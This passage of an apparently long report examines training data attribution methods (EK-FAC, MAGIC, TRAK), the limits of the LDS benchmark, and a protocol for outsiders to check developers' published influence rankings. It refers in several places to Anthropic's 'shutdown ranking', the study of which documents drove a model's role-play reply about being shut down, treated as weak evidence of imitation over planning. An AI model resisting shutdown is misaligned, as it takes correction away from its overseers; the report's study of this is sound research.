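| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 34 |

The methods that used the most information about the training run again did best on GPT-2. But SOURCE's score fell from 0.773 on GPT-2 to 0.275 on the Qwen model, well below EK-FAC's. This complicates Quirke and colleagues' advice to choose the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows.

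MAGIC's correlation was only 0.833 even though its derivative is exact. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a passage is a much larger one. The effects may also have been small enough for rounding to matter. The optimiser may have contributed too, because Liu and colleagues used a standard AdamW constant of 10⁻⁸, whereas Quirke's team added a separate constant of 10⁻⁶, which can make training smoother.

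These runs lasted only 16 steps at a low learning rate, so the final model was close to the starting one. That favours methods such as EK-FAC that use only one checkpoint, so the higher correlations do not show that EK-FAC would do as well on a long run. MAGIC ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters when training every parameter, but Quirke and colleagues applied it to a model of 7 billion parameters by fine-tuning only a small set of added weights.

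The two versions of EK-FAC used the same damping rule and had almost the same fidelity, but this doesn't show that they ranked the same passages first. If two rankings have correlations a and b with the truth, their correlation with each other can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For 0.664 and 0.681, this is about −0.1. Two implementations of one method would probably agree far better than that, but confirming it requires comparing their lists directly.

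### The limits of the LDS as a referee

Most comparisons in this field rely on the LDS, which takes a lot of compute and can mislead in several ways. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 ResNet-9 models and 8,000 copies of GPT-2 to study the errors in the LDS.

Training randomness lowers the score of every method. Let v be the variance in a model's output due to training randomness, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With R retrainings per subset, the measured Pearson correlation is the true one multiplied by

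1 / √(1 + v/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated v at 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText. At those values, even a perfect method would score only 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on WikiText with one retraining per subset, or 0.77 and 0.96 with five. This limit should not change the order of two methods tested on the same models, but their scores are not comparable with those from a study that used a different number of retrainings. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it. Their correction matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

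Testing more queries, even thousands, doesn't remove these errors. All the queries share the same retrained models, so an unusual training run can affect many of them at once. Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation. For a true value of 0.5 and normally distributed outputs, the average estimate is about 0.09 too low with four subsets and 0.01 too low with 50. After correcting for this bias, estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

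The average LDS can hide large differences between queries, as can the average correlation between two pipelines. Someone checking the shutdown ranking therefore needs the method's LDS on the shutdown query.

The LDS also depends on the test's design. Kreer and colleagues found that every method's LDS rose when they scored a smaller set of training examples. *ExPLAIND* (2025) presents a method for attributing a single training run. On MNIST, the method had the highest LDS when the subsets left out almost none of the training data, but it fell behind TRAK when they left out more. *ExPLAIND* also points out that the usual LDS tests predictions about the average run, which puts a method designed for one run at a disadvantage.

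Adding up scores can fail even when every score is correct. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group deserves a quarter of the credit. Any two groups therefore total one half, but four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. The scores cannot rank the pairs, so the LDS is undefined. In a retraining experiment with eight groups of facts that a model had to combine, one fitted predictor had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results when it used whole subsets, but an LDS of 0.386 when the researchers reduced it to one score per group. A low LDS may therefore mean that the documents interact in ways that a ranked list cannot represent.

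Finally, a high LDS does not guarantee a reliable top ten. If documents' effects are additive, the Pearson version of the LDS equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects across all the documents. Suppose ten documents each have an effect of 10, and another 10,000 have effects of 1 or −1 in equal numbers. Method A gives five of the ten important documents a score of zero and scores every other document correctly. Method B gives zero to the other five important documents instead. Both methods' scores have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true effects, but their top-five lists have no documents in common.

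When two teams disagree about the top of a list, they therefore need to test those documents. They can retrain without the documents that only A ranks highly, then without those that only B ranks highly, and then without a random set of the same size. Quirke and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on their 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the 10% of training tokens that MAGIC scored as most influential for biosecurity questions raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. If removing A's documents raises the loss much more than removing B's, and repeated runs give the same result, A's list better identifies the training documents that the model's performance depended on.

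## Reproducing a developer's published ranking with the full corpus

Suppose Anthropic gave an outside team the entire pretraining corpus behind its shutdown ranking. The team could check that the spaceship passage was there, count its near-copies and measure how common such fiction is. But it could not compute any influence scores, because they require gradients from the trained model. Even with the weights, the team would still need the developer's settings, and it would have to decide how to interpret any differences between its ranking and the published one.

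### What two developer studies disclose

Grosse and colleagues studied Anthropic's research models, and Ruis and colleagues studied models from the AI company Cohere. Both groups describe their pipelines in detail. The last column of the table lists what someone with only the corpus would still lack.

| Setting | Grosse and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Final pretrained weights of four models, 810 million to 52 billion parameters | Base and fine-tuned versions of Command R, 7 and 35 billion parameters | The weights |
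| Queries | Full list in an appendix | 80 per model, with the models' answers, in the supplement | Nothing |
| Candidates | The 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap, or at least 10 million unfiltered | 5 million documents spread across training | The identities of the sampled documents |
| Curvature data | No number of sequences in the methods section | 100,000 documents spread evenly through pretraining | The identities of the documents |
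| Damping | 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue | No value in the main text, which leaves details of the Hessian to an appendix | The eigenvalues, which depend on the weights |
| Layers | MLP only | MLP only | The weights |
| Normalisation | None | By the answer's information content, then by gradient norm for reading the top documents | The model's probabilities and gradients |
| Code | Equations in the paper; Kronfluence is a public implementation of EK-FAC | Internal code, checked against a public implementation | The developers' own code |

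An outsider with the full corpus could rebuild one step, the word-overlap filter, if they also knew how Anthropic split the text into tokens and sequences. Grosse and colleagues give the filter's formula and constant, so the outsider could then recover the 10,000 candidates for a query.

Scoring the full corpus does not let an outsider recreate a developer's random sample, and it can make a faithful pipeline look wrong. If the developer scored a random 1% of the corpus, the tenth document on its list would rank roughly thousandth in the full corpus, so identical settings would probably give an almost entirely different top ten. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

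The Cohere study used two sets of weights for each model. It took the document gradients and the curvature from the base model, and the answers and the query gradients from the fine-tuned model. The 35-billion-parameter model that Cohere has published was trained further and matches neither set, so scores computed from it would be for a different model.

A published list may also differ from the raw ranking. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came from very few tokens often looked irrelevant, so they usually left them out of the examples they showed. Their test divides the square root of the sum of the squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if a single token accounts for all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens contribute equally, and 0.58 if three do. They flagged sequences that scored above two-thirds. They do not know whether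 these sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence, so an outsider would want to see the omitted sequences too.

Missing code is a smaller obstacle. Ruis and colleagues report that scores from their internal code correlated above 0.99 with scores from a public EK-FAC implementation. The resulting rankings could still differ slightly at the top.

### Why access to the corpus is not enough

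A developer's published ranking depends on the model, the query and the settings as well as the corpus, so access to the full corpus is not enough to reproduce it. Different reasonable settings can produce different rankings, and researchers have not agreed on a standard for choosing the settings.

If all three are true, two competent teams with the same corpus and weights could publish different lists without either refuting the developer. The developer could also dismiss any failed reproduction by objecting to the outsider's settings, or choose a method that favors the claim it wants to make.

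The evidence for the second step is strong. Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between families of methods, and this was consistent across model families and sizes, so testing another model would not remove the disagreement.

The third step is more open to challenge because there are several standards, and they test different things. The LDS tests how well an estimate predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets, whereas the PBRF takes the damping and checkpoint as given. Neither standard determines which question a user ought to ask.

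However, if a developer states what its scores estimate, there is much less freedom in how to compute them. If it says that they estimate the PBRF at a particular checkpoint, with a particular damping and set of layers, the choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC becomes a matter of accuracy, which a more accurate solver can settle. The argument is therefore strongest against a list that a developer presents simply as "the most influential documents".

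### Releasing the weights and settings

Developers could release everything another team needs to rerun the same pipeline on the same materials. Bergson, the library from Quirke and colleagues, already makes this easier because each command saves its settings in a form that another team can use to launch the same calculation.

Dai and colleagues' study of grammar is a good example of disclosure. They list the layers they included and left out, the damping rule, the sentences used to fit the curvature, the loss and the checkpoint chosen for each of their five models. They also give the Kronfluence version.

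They also tested one of their less obvious choices. EK-FAC normally uses gradients for words sampled from the model's predictions, but they used gradients for the words that actually came next. For one phenomenon and a sample of 500,000 sentences, the two versions' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.998 and shared 97% of their top 60,000 sentences. That setting is therefore less of a concern, at least for lists of that length.

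Small changes can affect even a careful reproduction. Dai and colleagues rebuilt an earlier study's grammar filters from its published code, but used a newer version of the sentence parser and removed the end-of-sentence markers. The filter for passive sentences then flagged 4.30% of the training data instead of the reported 2.67%. They also could not recreate the original models exactly, because the study's code did not fix the initial parameters.

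Hardware is another limit. In tests by Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC ran without modification on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using one machine with eight A100 GPUs. The smaller Cohere model is within that range, but the models with 35 and 52 billion parameters would need more hardware or extra engineering.

A successful rerun would make bugs, missing settings and invented results much less likely, but it would not confirm the developer's interpretation. Grosse and colleagues treat their role-playing results, including the shutdown ranking, as weak evidence that the model was imitating text instead of planning. They reason that planning should have brought up sequences about complex plans, and they saw none. But they point out that if the model had learned to plan from a great many examples, each one might have too little influence to reach the top of the ranking. Reproducing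 the same list would leave both explanations open.

Access to the corpus and weights would allow a more informative test of the Cohere study. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to only 7.4% of reasoning questions in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and to none for the larger one. They conclude that the models learned general procedures instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the documents that mattered may instead have been so rare that their sample missed them.

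They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain relevant answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual reasoning steps in documents outside the top 500. An outsider could search the whole corpus for documents that contain the answers, score only those, and check where they would fall in the original ranking. This would take far less computation than scoring every document.

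### Claims about kinds of documents

A second reply is that exact ranks may not matter, because a claim that tutorials help a model do arithmetic could remain true even if each pipeline ranked different tutorials highest.

The main claims in the Cohere study are of this type. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that explained how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected from their share of the training data. Individual positions in the ranking were less dependable. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

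The corpus is valuable for checking such claims because their significance depends on how common each kind of document is. If StackExchange supplied 20% of the top documents, that would be notable if it made up 2% of the corpus, but not if it made up 20%.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, tested whether attribution is more stable for groups of training tasks than for individual tasks. They studied a small model that makes predictions from tables of data, trained on 5,000 artificial tasks. Because they generated the tasks, they knew which mechanisms had produced each one, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. They compared rankings of individual tasks across seeds and checkpoints, then averaged the scores by mechanism and compared the rankings of mechanisms.

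The table shows the average Spearman correlations. The last column shows how much more the model's performance fell after removing the top 10% of tasks than after removing a random 10%. Performance is the average ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Stability of individual tasks | Stability after grouping | Extra fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
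| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

Grouping helped every method, but Bouadi and colleagues call the improvement modest. Their introduction gives slightly different figures, 0.82 before grouping and 0.86 after, without naming a method. The two correlations are also hard to compare because one covers 5,000 tasks and the other only a few mechanisms. With five mechanisms, for example, swapping two adjacent ranks would lower a perfect correlation to 0.9.

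A stable ranking can still be wrong. The similarity method produced fairly stable rankings, but removing its top-ranked tasks did less damage than removing random ones.

A method can rank many documents of one kind near the top without finding the ones that matter. When Bouadi and colleagues looked for the source of errors caused by shortcuts, shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the training data, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest did 0.030 more damage than removing random shortcut tasks, compared with 0.023 more for TracIn.

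Real text rarely has such clear labels. Ruis and colleagues used a larger Cohere model to help describe their top documents, so a second team would need the same categories and instructions. Several pipelines may also share a bias, such as the bias towards short texts that normalisation can cause.

Claims about kinds of documents are therefore more likely to survive a change of pipeline, but they need their own evidence.

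### Removing the documents and retraining

The third reply avoids much of the dispute about settings. A team can test its list, however it was produced, by removing the listed documents, retraining and observing how the model changes.

Dai and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing 60,000 influential sentences for each grammatical phenomenon. Each retrained model had the same initial parameters, data order and training settings as the model it was compared with. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing matched random sentences in all 75 comparisons, which covered every phenomenon in five models.

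The largest effect was on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized". Accuracy was 50.7% after removing random sentences but 6.3% after removing the influential ones. It was 58.7% after removing sentences chosen for their word overlap with the queries, so shared vocabulary does not explain the drop.

The results also held when Dai and colleagues changed their own choices. Across all 15 phenomena, the median extra loss of accuracy stayed at about 12 percentage points when they evaluated the models at two other points in training. When they repeated the test on two phenomena and removed only 20,000 sentences, the losses were smaller but still larger than those from removing random sentences.

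The size of the damage is harder to interpret because it tended to be greatest for phenomena that the original models handled badly, with a correlation of −0.78 between original accuracy and extra loss. A large drop may therefore reflect both how much the sentences taught the model and how fragile its ability was.

This kind of test supports a claim about a group, but not about the order within it. Reversing the ranking of the 60,000 sentences would not change the retraining result. Checking a top-ten list requires testing those ten documents, whose effects may be too small to detect. For one of Anthropic's test dialogues, in which an assistant rejects a proposal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness, the top sequence for the largest model had a score of 0.126. On Grosse and colleagues' interpretation, adding another copy of that sequence would make the whole reply only about 13% more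 likely.

Retraining also takes far more computation than scoring. Dai and colleagues needed about 190 GPU-hours to compute their influence scores and about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs to train their 275 models, each with only 67 million parameters. Training that many models with tens of billions of parameters each would be impractical for almost any outsider.

Ruis and colleagues instead tested their method on smaller fine-tuning runs. In one, they removed 300 training examples, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest with five random seeds, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose to 23.05 after removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC, compared with 22.45 for TracIn and 22.15 for random examples. This is evidence that the method can find influential examples, but it doesn't test their rankings of the pretraining documents.

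An outsider could remove a large model's top-ranked documents from a small model's training data, but it is unclear how well the result would apply to the large model. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in similar ways. They also cite opposing evidence from Grosse and colleagues, who found that larger models draw on text that shares less vocabulary with the query.

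Access to the corpus helps most with removal tests. A team with the corpus, the training recipe and the published list can run one without the developer's weights. The result could support or weaken a claim about what models tend to learn from the documents, but it could not confirm the scores for the original model.

### A protocol for checking a ranking

The three replies suggest a sequence of checks, each of which tests a different part of the developer's claim.

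1. State the claim. The team says whether it is checking a list, the influence of particular documents on one model, a kind of document, or the effect of removal. It also names the target quantity.
2. Fix the tolerance before computing any scores. For example, a rerun might have to match at least nine of the top ten documents, and a document might count as robust if it stays in the top ten in at least 80% of pipelines. The team also chooses the alternative settings at this stage.
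3. Rerun the original pipeline. If the result falls outside the tolerance, the team looks for a bug or missing setting before trying anything else.
4. Vary the choices over a grid, using every combination of the alternative settings. The team excludes a pipeline only if it fails an accuracy test that the team specified in advance.
5. Report how often each document stays in the top k, and which settings make it drop out. If two settings produce very different lists, the diagnostic tests from the previous section can help explain why.
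6. If the claim is about removal, remove the documents and retrain, with a matched random group for comparison.

Pipelines that differ in curvature, layers or damping can share one pass over the documents, which reduces the extra computation the grid needs. Ruis and colleagues could hold about 80 query gradients in memory at once, which would be enough to test 18 pipelines on four queries.

### A worked example with 18 pipelines

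In an invented example, a developer publishes a top-ten ranking that includes documents A and B. The developer used EK-FAC on the MLP layers, with damping set to 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue. An outside team successfully reruns this pipeline, then tests every combination of three curvature methods, two sets of layers and three damping values, for a total of 18 pipelines including the original. The query, checkpoint and candidate documents stay the same.

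The table shows the number of damping values, out of three, at which each document stays in the top ten.

| Curvature method | Layers | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | MLP | 3 | 3 |
| EK-FAC | MLP and attention | 3 | 0 |
| ASTRA | MLP | 3 | 0 |
| ASTRA | MLP and attention | 3 | 0 |
| Projected gradients | MLP | 2 | 0 |
| Projected gradients | MLP and attention | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

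Document A passes the 80% threshold, which requires at least 15 pipelines. It drops out only when the team combines projected gradients with the heaviest damping. Document B does not pass the threshold, even though the rerun reproduced its published rank exactly.

B's high rank probably came from an error in EK-FAC. Switching from EK-FAC to ASTRA on the MLP layers keeps the target the same but solves the equation more accurately, and B then drops out of the top ten at all three damping values. If B had dropped out only when the team added the attention layers, its rank would have depended on the target, and the developer could have defended that rank as a correct answer to a narrower question.

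A total of 16 out of 18 does not mean there is an 89% chance that A is truly influential, because the pipelines share most of their inputs and may share the same mistakes. The totals also depend on the grid. If the team added nine more damping values for EK-FAC on the MLP layers and B stayed in the top ten each time, B's share would rise from 17% to 44% with no better evidence in its favour. The team therefore has to choose the grid in advance and publish the full table.

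### What a developer should release

A developer that cannot publish its weights or corpus could let an outside team run the calculations on the developer's computers, with settings the team chose beforehand. Otherwise, what the developer should release depends on the claim. Each item below adds to the ones before it.

- For the claim that a pipeline produced a particular list: the weights, queries and answers, the identities of the candidate and curvature documents, the full configuration, the software versions, the random seeds, and the scores of all candidates, including any left out of the published list.
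- For the claim that certain documents most affect one model's output: the exact target quantity, evidence that the scores estimate it accurately, and the number of pipelines in which each document stays near the top.
- For the claim that a kind of document matters: the definitions and labels of the categories, the instructions for assigning them, how common each category is in the corpus, and the results for control queries.
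- For the claim that removing the documents would change the model: the training code, initial parameters, data order and optimiser settings, along with the results of removal tests and their random controls.
- For the claim that training on the corpus tends to make certain documents influential: the rankings and removal results from several independently trained models.
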